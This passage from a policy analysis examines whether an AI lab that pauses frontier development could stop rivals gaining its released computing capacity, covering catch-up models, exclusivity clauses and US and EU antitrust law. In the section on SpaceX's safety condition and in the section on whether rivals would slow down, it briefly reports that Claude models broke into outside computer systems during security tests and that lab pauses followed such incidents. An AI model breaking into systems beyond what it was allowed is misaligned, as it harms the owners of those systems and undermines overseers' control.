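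The rival has then gained 13.4 months on the leader, 12 because the leader stood still and only about 1.4 because of the chips. The pausing lab could prevent the 1.4-month loss by keeping its capacity out of rivals' hands, possibly at great expense, but it would still lose the 12 months. Anthropic's published objections to a unilateral pause concern the 12-month loss.

The larger loss would be less than twelve months, however, if the rival had relied on the leader for ideas, if it also chose to slow down, or if the pausing lab could recover ground quickly afterwards.

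### Losing a leader to learn from

A lab that is behind can copy what the leader has shown to work. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. The follower can train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is usually called distillation. It can also adopt methods the leader has tested, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less.

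Drafting seems to matter a great deal to Chinese labs. ChinaTalk puts them six to seven months behind the American frontier and estimates that without drafting they would be 13 to 14 months behind. Much of this rests on IFP's estimate that distillation erases about half the lead that American labs should get from their extra computing. Epoch AI's similar but more tentative guess is that distillation would shrink a tenfold gap in computing several times over without closing it.

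Followers also learn from knowing that something is possible. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. Several labs likewise built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. A paused leader would stop providing such examples.

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* shows how this changes a chase. The follower's speed has two parts:

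$$\text{speed} = a + \delta G,$$

where $a$ is the speed of its own research, $G$ is its distance behind the leader, and $\delta$ is the share of that distance it closes each month by learning from the leader. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks, and so does the amount left to learn. The time to catch up is

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right),$$

where $G_0$ is the gap at the moment of the halt. With Gan's numbers, a follower that was six months behind needs 12 months to reach a halted leader. It would have needed only six if it could have kept up its old pace.

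The formula also gives the effect of the released chips. For small changes, making the follower's own research 1 percent faster cuts the catch-up time by 1 percent of the original lead, however much the follower had been learning from the leader. If the chips made a follower three months behind 12 percent faster, it would therefore catch up about ten days sooner. But if that follower depended on the leader as heavily as Gan's follower does, having nobody to copy would lengthen the catch-up time from three months to six, before subtracting those ten days.

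That comparison probably overstates the effect of one American lab pausing. Gan models two rival countries, and the 12-month figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project. ChinaTalk considers a slowdown across American labs. If only Anthropic paused, Chinese labs could still learn from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI would lose less, because a lab close to the frontier has less to copy. Rivals could also keep learning from the pausing lab's existing models while it sold access to them.

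A pause by the leader may also soon slow followers down less. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, followers will depend more on their own research and less on the leader.

Gan's model also suggests that a leader facing a weak follower could slow down a lot without being overtaken. In the main scenario, the leader can stay ahead by devoting about 0.86 percent of its computing capacity to capabilities research, because most of the follower's progress comes from copying. A leader with a strong competitor close behind would have to do much more capabilities research.

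### Customers who switch to rivals

A paused lab would gradually lose customers as its models fell behind, and its rivals would need chips to serve them. At first this could slow the rivals' research.

Suppose customers who need 3 units of computing move from the pausing lab to its rivals, and the lab keeps those 3 units for safety research. In the fixed-supply example, the rivals need 3 of the 12 released units to serve these customers, which leaves 9 for everyone's other uses. Rivals get half of those, so they can add 4.5 units to research instead of 6, and they move about 9 percent faster instead of 12 percent.

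The effect disappears if the pausing lab also releases those 3 units. The rivals can then rent enough extra capacity to serve the new customers without pushing up the price, and their research gain returns to 6 units.

The new customers would also bring in money. By Tom's Hardware's figures, Anthropic earned nearly $7 from paying customers in the first half of 2026 for every dollar it spent on computing to serve them. A rival with similar margins could soon buy more research chips than it had given up to serve the new customers. Taking on the paused lab's customers would therefore probably slow rivals for a few months at most and help them after that.

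Which rivals benefit depends on where the customers go. ChinaTalk argues that if American labs lost revenue in a slowdown, it wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese labs. If only one American lab paused, most of its customers would probably move to another American lab.

### Would rivals slow down too?

A rival might respond to a pause by slowing down too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each choose how much of their computing to devote to capabilities research. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. But faster research also makes a catastrophe more likely, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

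When all three labs compete, each puts 50 percent of its computing into capabilities research. If one lab cuts its share almost to zero, the other two cut theirs to 35 percent. Each of those two then has about an even chance of winning the prize, so it has a little less to gain from speed and more to lose in a catastrophe.

A cut of that size would outweigh the gain from the released chips in the earlier example. It would reduce rivals' research computing after the pause from 30 units to 21, below the 24 they started with. Their research would go about 6 percent slower than before the pause. Gan's model doesn't transfer any chips between labs, so combining it with the earlier example gives only a rough indication.

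The result also depends on the size of the cut and on Gan's assumptions. If the first lab cuts its research share only to 10 percent, its rivals stay at 46 percent. They could even speed up after a very slight cut, depending on how large the prize is compared with what each lab would keep anyway. Companies that think catastrophe is much less likely than Gan's 75 percent would have less reason to hold back. Gan assumes each lab chooses one research share for the whole period, but rivals might treat a short pause as a chance to get ahead.

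*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any time. Each firm earns more as its own models improve and less as its rival's do. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and if the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

Both firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms follow a pattern the paper calls pacing. The leader advances a chosen distance beyond what safety knowledge covers, then pauses until either that knowledge or its rival catches up. The follower races until it draws level. Once they are tied, both pause if they aren't too far beyond the safe level. At intermediate risk, either racing or pacing can be stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

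Released chips do limited harm under pacing. They help the follower catch up sooner, by ten days in the earlier example, but the follower then stops too and never builds a lead. Under racing, the follower keeps going and retains the full benefit of the extra capacity. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while, so a pausing lab has another reason to want its rivals' work open to inspection.

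Real labs have given mixed signals about whether they would slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh recount that after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower frontier development in September 2026, the heads of several competing companies voiced support. But Gan notes that the White House accord six AI and chip companies signed later that month doesn't limit how fast they may develop AI. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer followed security incidents involving their own models, so they are poor evidence that one lab's restraint leads another to hold back.

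A lab that paused would probably influence competitors more if it explained what had alarmed it and let them test their own models for the same problem. A competitor that found the problem would have its own reason to stop. A vague announcement would be easier to dismiss as a commercial setback.

### Catching up after the pause

A lab that resumes research after a pause can move faster than it did before if its computing kept growing during the pause. Gan (2026) calculates this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* for a lab whose computing doubles every six months. After a one-year pause, the lab has four times as much computing. It can then follow the path it would have taken without the pause, exactly a year late, using one-eighth of its computing for capabilities research instead of half.

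If the paused lab goes back to using half, it gains on its rivals. Suppose two equally capable labs have the same amount of computing, and one pauses for a year. Under Gan's assumptions, the paused lab restarts 12 months behind, is about five months behind a year later, and is a little over two months behind a year after that. It might catch up even faster by copying the lab that is ahead.

Five months could still be too many, because an uninterrupted lab completes Gan's whole scenario in 18 months. If the pause began at the start of that period, the rival would finish six months after the restart, with the paused lab still more than seven months behind.

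The lab's recovery also depends on how much capacity it gave up. If its computing stood still during the pause and then resumed its old growth, the lab would stay a year behind. If it released 12 of its 20 units and restarted with 40 percent of the computing it would otherwise have had, it would still be about ten months behind a year later.

In this example, losing the released chips would therefore delay the lab's recovery by about five months. Over the same two years, those chips would put its rivals only about a month and a half ahead of where they would otherwise have been, even if the rivals' advantage grew along with their own computing. A lab that plans to return to the frontier has more reason to worry about getting its capacity back than about what rivals do with it in the meantime.

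## Could an exclusivity term keep the capacity from rivals?

An exclusivity term could keep a particular cluster from rival labs, but it would often barely reduce their total capacity. The cluster's new tenants would rent less elsewhere, and rivals could rent the capacity those tenants no longer needed. The term works best on large, modern clusters that rivals can't easily replace.

A lab may already have exclusive use of the machines it rents, as OpenAI does at CoreWeave, but only while its contract lasts. To control who gets them next, the lab needs a promise from the provider that still applies after the rental ends.

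### Terms that bind the lab

The best-known exclusivity deal in AI restricted only the lab. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI had to run its work on Azure, but Microsoft could still sell Azure to other developers. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to supply the French company Mistral with computing to train and run its models.

Microsoft loosened the restriction in stages. In January 2025, it replaced its exclusivity over new capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the chance to supply that capacity before going elsewhere. Microsoft gave up this right in October 2025, when OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services. An amendment in April 2026 also allowed OpenAI to sell all its products through any cloud, although Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner and usually gets new products first.

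None of these terms limited whom Microsoft could serve, so if OpenAI had paused under the original deal, its exclusivity promise would have given it no say over who used the machines it left idle.

### Terms that bind the provider

Cerebras, which makes AI chips and rents out machines built around them, has accepted the kind of limit a pausing lab would want. In its prospectus, Cerebras (2026) warns that some customer agreements, including OpenAI's, restrict it from selling certain products and services to "certain named competitors" of those customers. Cerebras doesn't name the competitors in the warning, but says the restrictions could hinder business with major technology companies that lead the AI industry. It filed its OpenAI contract with parts removed, so outsiders can't check all the terms.

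OpenAI got this promise along with a very large order. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it is adding 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity. Cerebras values the deal at more than $20 billion, about 40 times its 2025 revenue. OpenAI also lent Cerebras about $1 billion to help build the capacity. In return, Cerebras gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 33.4 million shares for almost nothing. At Cerebras's offering price, those shares would be worth about $6.2 billion, though OpenAI can buy all of them only if it eventually buys 2 gigawatts of capacity.

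A lab about to pause has much less to offer a provider in return for exclusivity. It would be asking the provider to turn away customers while buying less itself, so it would probably have to pay for exclusivity separately. It would get better terms by negotiating exclusivity when it first placed its order.

The Cerebras restriction may also leave competitors on OpenAI's list a way to use Cerebras chips. Amazon plans to install Cerebras machines in its own data centres and rent them to its cloud customers, who might include those competitors unless the restriction covers resale. The deal is also poor evidence that a provider would accept a similar limit on its best training clusters, because OpenAI is buying capacity for inference.

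Chip makers can also influence who rents computing capacity. In July 2026, Nvidia introduced its AI Compute Partnership, which helps cloud companies finance purchases of its chips. Nvidia would rent back capacity that a cloud company couldn't sell and take a share of the company's rental revenue. Nvidia said the intended customers were start-ups, model builders, enterprises, research organisations and regional AI companies.

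By late August, the conditions were in dispute. Citing the Wall Street Journal, The Next Web's *Nvidia has paused parts of the revenue-sharing programme it launched in July* (2026) reports that Nvidia halted some transactions after its staff raised antitrust concerns and partners objected to the conditions. The issue for a pausing lab is whether Nvidia could limit who rented the chips. A list of intended customers doesn't by itself exclude anyone else, and it is unclear whether the conditions would have kept out any particular lab. Nvidia denied that it had abandoned the programme. A spokesperson said that it "is still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand", according to the news site WDEZ.

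Nvidia's promise to rent back unsold capacity could also weaken a lab's exclusivity term. If a provider couldn't rent a cluster to rivals and found no other customer, it might rent the cluster to Nvidia. Nvidia could then offer it to a rival unless the lab's contract required the provider to impose the same limit on Nvidia.

### SpaceX's claim that it can take capacity back

SpaceX has claimed a right to take back capacity from a lab for safety reasons. After the Colossus 1 deal in May 2026, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX would supply AI companies that were taking the right steps to make their AI good for humanity. In a post that Willison quotes, he added that SpaceX could take back the capacity if Anthropic's AI did anything to "harm humanity".

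The right may not be in the contract. Fortune (2026) notes that the press release did not mention it, and Euronews (2026) reports that nobody had confirmed whether the contract included it. Willison presumes that Musk would decide what counted as harm, which would make the condition a new supply risk for Anthropic.

SpaceX hardly needs the condition once its 90-day exit right takes effect. According to Gizmodo, Musk said SpaceX, not Anthropic, asked for the short initial term. He has also given a commercial reason for leaving. SpaceX could take the capacity back if its own supply became "super tight", Jain (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal*.

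The first real test of the safety condition came that summer, when Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. SpaceX continued to supply Anthropic. It may have judged that the incidents did not amount to harming humanity, but its decision shows that such a vague condition requires little of a provider.

The condition also gives a pausing lab no control over the next tenant. If SpaceX took Colossus 1 back, it could use the site for Grok or rent it to Google. To keep a safety condition on the machines, a lab would have to get the provider to apply it to later customers. The condition would also need a clearer trigger, such as a tenant's failure to report a serious security incident, and an independent person to decide whether that had happened.

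### Four clauses a lab could negotiate

A provider would price an exclusivity term at roughly what it expected to lose by accepting it. Suppose a rival would pay $100 million a month for a pausing lab's cluster, or $90 million if it couldn't use the cluster for frontier training. The best offer from any other customer is $80 million.

| Clause | What the provider gives up | What the lab would probably pay for a year |
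|---|---|---|
| Bar on named rivals | $20 million a month | $240 million |
| Bar on frontier training | $10 million a month | $120 million |
| Right of first refusal | Some time, and perhaps some bidders | Little, or $1.2 billion if it matches a rival's offer |
| Paid holding period | $100 million a month, less savings on electricity | Up to $1.2 billion |

A bar on named rivals would stop the provider from renting the cluster to the listed labs. It should also cover their subsidiaries and anyone who rents capacity on their behalf. An auditor could check the provider's direct customers by comparing its records with the list. Resellers would be harder to check, because the provider may not know whose work they run.

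If the provider broke its promise not to rent the capacity to rivals, the lab could ask a court to stop the rental. It could also claim damages, but it would struggle to put a price on a rival's faster progress. The contract could set the damages in advance. American courts generally enforce such a sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it is a punishment. At a minimum, the lab should be able to recover what it paid for the promise.

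The bar would also cost the lab more if it later defaulted on its rent. The provider would deduct $80 million a month from the lab's debt instead of the $100 million that a rival would have paid, so the lab would owe $20 million more for each remaining month.

If the contract barred only frontier training, rivals could still rent the cluster for other work, such as serving customers. The contract would need a measurable limit, such as a ban on any training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in California's SB 53 law. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, running at 40 percent of its maximum speed, would reach that total in about a month.

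The provider could look for jobs that keep thousands of chips working together for weeks. A tenant could hide such a job by splitting it between sites. It could also obey the rule but free its own machines for training by moving its customer traffic onto the cluster. The contract with the tenant should let the provider suspend a prohibited job immediately, and the pausing lab should have a claim against the provider if it fails to act.

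If the lab had a right of first refusal, the provider would have to show it any offer for the cluster and give it perhaps 15 days to match the terms. The lab could use the right to restart its own work or bring in a tenant it trusted. If it didn't match a rival's offer, it would owe nothing, but the rival would get the cluster.

If the provider leased the cluster to a new tenant without first showing the lab the offer, the tenant's arrival would reveal the breach. The lab could then ask a court to block the new lease, or claim damages. The provider could also bundle the cluster with other products, such as future chips, so that the lab can't tell what price it has to match. The contract should therefore require a separate price for the cluster.

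The lab could pay the provider to keep the cluster idle and off the market while the lab decided whether to return. This could cost less than continuing the original rental, because the provider would save electricity and the lab could commit for a shorter time. The provider would probably still want close to what a rival would pay.

This promise is the easiest to check, because nobody could run a site the size of Colossus 1 without a large rise in its electricity use. The lab could require access to the meter readings. If the provider used the machines, the lab should get its holding fee back and be able to reclaim the cluster immediately.

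Companies already pay to influence who uses a data centre, as Nvidia reportedly did with its deposit at Abilene.

### How rivals could gain capacity anyway

A term that bars rivals from renting the capacity can fail even if the provider obeys it. Suppose the pausing lab releases 12 units that only ordinary customers may rent. If those customers rent it all and need no more capacity than before, they give up 12 units elsewhere, which rivals then rent.

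Ordinary customers would probably keep some of the extra capacity, because rents would fall. In the earlier example with fixed supply, rivals and ordinary customers each used 40 units, and rivals gained 6 of the 12 released units without a bar. With a bar, ordinary customers would take all 12 and give up 6 of their old units to rivals. Each group would end up with 46 units, the same as without the bar.

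The bar reduces the rivals' gain only if ordinary customers can't give up enough capacity that rivals can use. The table below assumes that rivals would gain 6 units without the bar and would use any new capacity for research.

| Usable capacity that ordinary customers can give up | Rivals' gain with the bar | Increase in rivals' research speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 units or more | 6 units | 12% |
| 3 units | 3 units | 6% |
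| None | None | None |

If the released capacity is one big training cluster, the provider might divide it among many smaller customers. These customers would leave behind small clusters in different places, which a rival could use for inference or small experiments but couldn't easily combine for a large training run.

This makes a bar on rivals more useful for some sites than for others. Tom's Hardware describes Colossus 2 as a much larger site that uses only Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, while Colossus 1 has an awkward mixture of chips. A rival shut out of Colossus 1 could serve its customers from many other places but would have much more trouble replacing Colossus 2.

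An exclusivity term could hurt or help rivals, depending on the chips involved. If ordinary customers moved from older chips to a pausing lab's modern Nvidia cluster, rivals would get only the older chips, which they might not want. But if those customers moved from Nvidia chips to the lab's Trainium machines, rivals would probably be better off than without the term, because few of them could have used the Trainium machines immediately and they would get Nvidia chips instead.

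Existing contracts would slow the process, since a customer with a three-year lease can't easily leave. New customers are more flexible. A drug company looking for its first large cluster could take the barred one, and a rival could then use the site the drug company would otherwise have chosen. Over a pause of a year or more, many customers would have time to make such choices, so the bar would probably become less effective.

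The provider could also make the swap itself by moving ordinary customers into the barred cluster and offering their old machines to a rival. The lab could prevent this by asking the provider to rent nothing to the named rivals. But customers could still move in from other providers, freeing machines that those providers could rent to rivals. Only an agreement among several providers would prevent that.

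A paid holding period avoids the problem because nobody moves into the cluster. In the example above, it costs about five times as much as a bar on named rivals, but it prevents the whole 6-unit gain. A bar that cut the gain to 3 units would be better value. But if ordinary customers could easily give up 6 usable units, the lab would spend $240 million on the bar without reducing the gain.

### Exclusive dealing under American law

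American courts often allow exclusive contracts. The legal risk depends mainly on how much of the market a contract closes to competitors and for how long.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually judge an exclusive contract between a supplier and a customer under the "rule of reason", comparing how much it harms competition with how much it helps competition.

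The leading case is *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961). A Florida power company had agreed to buy all the coal for a new power station from one supplier for 20 years. The Supreme Court defined the market by the product and the area in which buyers could realistically find other sellers, then considered whether the contract closed a substantial share of that market to competitors. The share was less than 1 percent, and the Court upheld the contract.

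*Tampa Electric* concerned a buyer that had promised to use one seller. Under a bar on named rivals, the seller instead promises to refuse certain buyers. A court could still ask how much of the supply those buyers had lost. In the earlier example, the bar covers 12 of the market's 100 units. A federal appeals court noted in *United States v. Microsoft* (2001) that a successful section 1 claim against exclusive dealing usually requires the deal to close off roughly 40 or 50 percent of the market.

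The result could change if a court counted only large, connected clusters as the market. If that market had 30 units and the pausing lab's cluster accounted for 12 of them, the exclusivity term would close 40 percent of it to rivals. The lab would face a similar problem if it persuaded a provider with 40 of the full market's 100 units to rent nothing to its rivals, because that would close 40 percent of the supply to them instead of 12 percent.

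A short bar is legally safer. In *Roland Machinery v. Dresser* (1984), a federal appeals court treated exclusive contracts that a party could end in less than a year as presumptively lawful. A court might therefore uphold a six-month bar but not a five-year one, although it would also consider how easily the excluded labs could find other capacity.

Section 2 of the Sherman Act bars a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by improperly excluding competitors. This law would matter most if the pausing lab dominated its market. Rivals could then argue that the lab had stopped developing better models and was paying providers to keep anyone else from overtaking it.

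Section 3 of the Clayton Act specifically addresses exclusive dealing, but it probably wouldn't apply to rented cloud capacity, which courts generally treat as a service. The section covers sales and leases of "goods, wares, merchandise, machinery, supplies, or other commodities". It would cover a sale of Cerebras machines and might cover Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom.

Even for equipment, section 3 covers only a condition that stops the buyer or lessee from dealing with the seller's competitors. A pausing lab's clause would stop the seller from supplying the lab's competitors, so it would fall outside section 3 for that reason too. The Sherman Act has neither limit, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can separately challenge unfair methods of competition in services.

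In January 2025, FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the partnerships gave the cloud companies some exclusivity rights and committed the labs to spend much of the investment on those companies' services. They warned that such deals could affect other developers' access to computing and make it harder for the labs to switch providers.

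The staff did not conclude that the partnerships were illegal, and they wrote before most of the large contracts of 2026. They mainly examined arrangements that tied labs to providers. A promise to refuse rival labs would restrict access to computing more directly, so the FTC would probably take an interest if the capacity was large.

### Exclusive dealing under European law

European law could also apply if the clause affected competition in the EU, even if the data centre was in the United States. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, with some exceptions. A general exemption covers many contracts between suppliers and customers if neither has more than 30 percent of its market.

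A lab's contract with CoreWeave might qualify for the exemption, depending on how regulators defined the markets. A contract with Google would be less likely to qualify, because the exemption usually doesn't cover agreements between competitors. Without the exemption, the companies would have to show that the restriction produced economic or technical benefits, gave consumers a fair share of them, went no further than necessary, and left substantial competition in place.

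Safety benefits might count in the clause's favour if the companies could connect them to better or more reliable products. But the companies would have trouble showing that the restriction was necessary if rivals could rent similar capacity elsewhere. A clause that rivals could easily get round would do less harm to competition, but it would also do less for safety.

Article 102 prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. A dominant lab that paid providers to refuse its competitors would risk breaching it, as would a dominant provider that adopted such a policy itself. Either could try to defend its conduct as objectively necessary for safety.

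A similar defence failed in *Hilti* (1991). Hilti, which made nail guns, argued that it had kept other manufacturers' nails out of its tools because those nails were unsafe. An EU court rejected the argument, partly because British authorities had the power to deal with dangerous products and Hilti had not asked them to act. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over the most capable general-purpose models, so a court might expect a worried lab to go to the Commission before trying to keep computing capacity from its rivals.

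### Safety benefits and harm to excluded labs

A pausing lab could argue that a temporary bar gives everyone more time to make AI safe. American courts would be reluctant to accept this defence, because they generally don't let companies justify a restriction by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. The lab would have a better case if the clause also served an ordinary business purpose, such as protecting its investment in the cluster or letting the lab restart later.

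The safety argument is also weak if the list simply names the lab's strongest competitors. One of them might have better safeguards than the labs that aren't on the list. Excluding that lab could leave the cluster to a less careful developer or slow that lab's safety research.

Barring rivals from the capacity would mostly hurt labs that rent their computing power. Google and Meta own large amounts of capacity, so they could continue with their own machines. OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller developers would have fewer alternatives and might have to raise prices or restrict access. If the pausing lab worried most about Google, barring rivals from its rented clusters would probably do little to slow Google.

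A condition based on conduct would be fairer than a list of named rivals. For example, the provider could rent to any lab that lets independent experts test its models and reports serious security incidents. Rivals could then qualify, and the pausing lab might persuade them to adopt better safeguards. The condition would still need to be precise, and the pausing lab shouldn't decide whether its competitors have met it.

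A paid holding period is easier to defend than a bar on named rivals because it applies equally to all potential tenants and resembles the reservations labs already make, especially if the lab plans to use the cluster again within a few months. That defence would weaken if a dominant lab kept renewing the reservation with no intention of returning, since it would be paying mainly to keep the capacity from everyone else.

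## Could providers lawfully withhold it together?

American and European competition law would probably forbid providers from agreeing with each other not to rent a paused lab's released capacity to rival labs, unless a government required or approved the agreement. A provider may refuse a rival on its own, but it gives up rent by doing so, and the rival can often go elsewhere. An agreement among providers would leave rivals fewer alternatives. No such agreement has come to light.

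### Why a provider would break ranks

Suppose two providers, A and B, each hold one cluster that a pausing lab has released. As in the example of exclusivity terms, a rival would pay $100 million a month for either cluster, and the best other customer would pay $80 million. Both want the pause to work, and each values keeping a cluster from rivals at $15 million a month, no matter which provider owns it. The table adds that value to the rent, in millions of dollars a month.

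| | B withholds | B re-lets to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | A gets 110, B gets 110 | A gets 95, B gets 115 |
| A re-lets to a rival | A gets 115, B gets 95 | A gets 100, B gets 100 |

Both providers are better off if both withhold the capacity than if both re-let it. But whatever B does, A gains $5 million a month by re-letting, because it collects $20 million more in rent and loses only $15 million in safety value. B has the same incentive, so without an agreement both would probably re-let.

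More generally, suppose $n$ providers hold one cluster each. If $c$ is the rent a provider gives up by withholding and $v$ is the value it puts on keeping one cluster from rivals, the providers would want an agreement but also want to break it when

$$v < c < nv.$$

In the example, that means a value between $10 million and $20 million. The providers wouldn't want an agreement below that range or need one above it. A provider as short of money as CoreWeave would probably be near the bottom of the range or below it.

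Each provider could try to deter the other from re-letting by threatening to do the same. A provider that cheated would gain $5 million a month until the other found out and retaliated, and then lose $10 million a month compared with what it would have earned if both had kept withholding. In a 12-month pause, cheating from the start would pay only if it stayed hidden for more than eight months, which is unlikely for a deal of this size. But the threat weakens near the end of the pause, and B can't retaliate quickly if it has already leased its cluster to someone else for three years.

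Providers might also withhold capacity to make money. In the earlier example of a 100-unit market, customers had a price response of 1, so they spent the same total amount whatever the price. Providers as a group would therefore receive the same revenue from those customers whether they rented out the 12 released units or left them empty, and leaving them empty would save on electricity. A court would have trouble telling an agreement to withhold capacity from an ordinary cartel.

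### Capacity outside the agreement

Suppose the largest American providers hold all 12 released units and all sign an agreement to rent no more capacity to rivals. Ordinary customers can still rent the released units. Those customers currently rent 10 units from small American providers and 5 from foreign providers that are also outside the agreement.

Ordinary customers could move into the released clusters and leave their old machines to rivals, as they could under a bar on named rivals. They could vacate up to 15 units outside the agreement, so rivals could still gain the same 6 units as with no restriction. The agreement would reduce that gain only if fewer than 6 of the vacated units were suitable for rivals, so even a few small providers could cancel its effect.

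Some outside providers would be eager to supply a rival. Obvious candidates include the Asian data centres that began seeking American customers in November, when they expected to lose Chinese ones.

Rivals that own data centres, such as Google and Meta, create another gap in the agreement. Google could shift some of its machines from ordinary cloud customers to its Gemini models while those customers rented the paused lab's old clusters. To prevent this, the agreement would have to restrict what Google did with its own chips.

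Like an exclusivity term, an agreement would work best for large, modern clusters. But the more of those clusters the participants controlled, the stronger the legal case against them would be.

### When a provider refuses on its own

American law gives a company wide freedom to choose its customers. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer that wasn't trying to create or maintain a monopoly could announce its terms in advance and refuse to sell to anyone who didn't follow them. Under this rule, CoreWeave could announce that it won't rent a paused lab's clusters to other frontier developers.

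Oracle could read the announcement and adopt the same policy. Similar behaviour isn't illegal by itself, because section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, but courts can infer an agreement from circumstances. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all of them as recipients and asked them to impose restrictions on other cinemas. Each distributor risked losing business if it acted alone. The distributors complied with much of the request, and the Supreme Court upheld a finding that they had conspired.

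Providers who withheld capacity would face a similar inference. In the table above, a provider that withholds alone gets $5 million a month less than if it re-let the capacity. If several providers withheld at the same time, a court could ask why each expected the others to join in. A provider that could show its own reasons, such as a safety policy adopted years earlier, would be in a better position.

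### When providers agree to refuse

A group boycott is an agreement among companies not to deal with someone. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), a small appliance shop claimed that a chain store next door had got manufacturers and distributors to agree not to supply it. The Supreme Court held that such an agreement would be illegal even though the shop was small and customers could buy appliances elsewhere.

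A pausing lab that asked its providers to shut out its rivals would be in much the same position as the chain store. Signing a separate contract with each provider might not protect it. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the retailer had organised a boycott of discount warehouse clubs by getting toy makers to restrict what they sold to the clubs. The toy makers had agreed on the understanding that their competitors would do the same. If Oracle promised a lab that it would refuse to serve rivals only as long as Microsoft did, a court could treat the lab's contracts with the two companies as one agreement between Oracle and Microsoft.

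Courts now condemn only some group boycotts outright and give the rest a full hearing under the rule of reason. Under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), they are most likely to condemn a boycott outright when the participants have market power or control something competitors need, try to put those competitors at a disadvantage, and have no plausible argument that the boycott makes the market more efficient.

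An agreement that included Google or SpaceX would be close to the kind courts condemn outright, because both companies would be denying chips to rival AI labs. CoreWeave and Oracle don't develop frontier models, so they would have a better chance of a full hearing if they acted without prompting from a lab. That chance would shrink if they agreed to leave the clusters empty, since courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output.

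Even with a full hearing, the providers would struggle to defend the agreement on safety grounds. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) points to *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called the argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public.

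The Court applied the same reasoning to a joint refusal in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). A group of dentists agreed to withhold X-rays that insurers wanted to use in deciding whether to pay for treatment. The dentists argued that insurers might misread the X-rays and harm patients. The Court rejected this defence even though it applied the rule of reason.

Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient about frontier AI, because the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside any transaction. But few companies would want to be the test case. If a rival had to pay an extra $20 million a month for other machines for a year, it would lose $240 million. American antitrust law triples damages, so the rival could claim $720 million, and it could generally collect the whole sum from any one of the providers that took part.

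European law would probably be at least as strict. In *Slovenská sporiteľňa* (2013), three Slovak banks agreed to close the accounts of a foreign-exchange company that competed with them. They argued that the company was operating in Slovakia without the required licence. The EU's highest court held that this didn't matter, because public authorities are responsible for enforcing the law. Providers that jointly refused a reckless lab would face the same objection. They would also struggle to qualify for an exemption, as a single provider would.

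### What changes when labs make the agreement

Lawyers have paid more attention to agreements among labs. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and other developers are told. They then pause work on similar models and publish no related research. They all resume work once the developers have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

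*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses four versions of the scheme, each of which has a rough equivalent for providers.

| Version | What labs do | Antitrust risk for labs | Equivalent for providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low | Each provider sets its own policy |
| Pausing agreement | Labs sign a contract to pause when any of them finds a dangerous model | High | Providers agree to refuse certain labs |
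| Mutual auditor | Each lab separately promises the same auditor that it will pause when told | In between | Each provider promises the same auditor that it will refuse labs that fail its tests |
| Pausing requirement | Labs obey a law | None | Providers obey a law |

The pausing agreement is risky because labs would be promising each other to develop and sell less. The features that make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties for leaving, also help prove that an agreement exists. Separate contracts with an auditor are easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still stop work at another. Felstead adds that even OpenAI's old charter could raise the issue, because it promises that OpenAI will stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first.

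Providers would be in a weaker position than labs in two ways. First, they would be restricting the work of a lab that never consented, whereas labs that agree to pause restrict their own work. Second, labs in Alaga and Schuett's scheme stop because a test has found something dangerous, but a provider that refused a rival merely because another lab had paused would have no such evidence about the rival. A mutual auditor could provide that evidence by testing each lab that wanted to rent the capacity.

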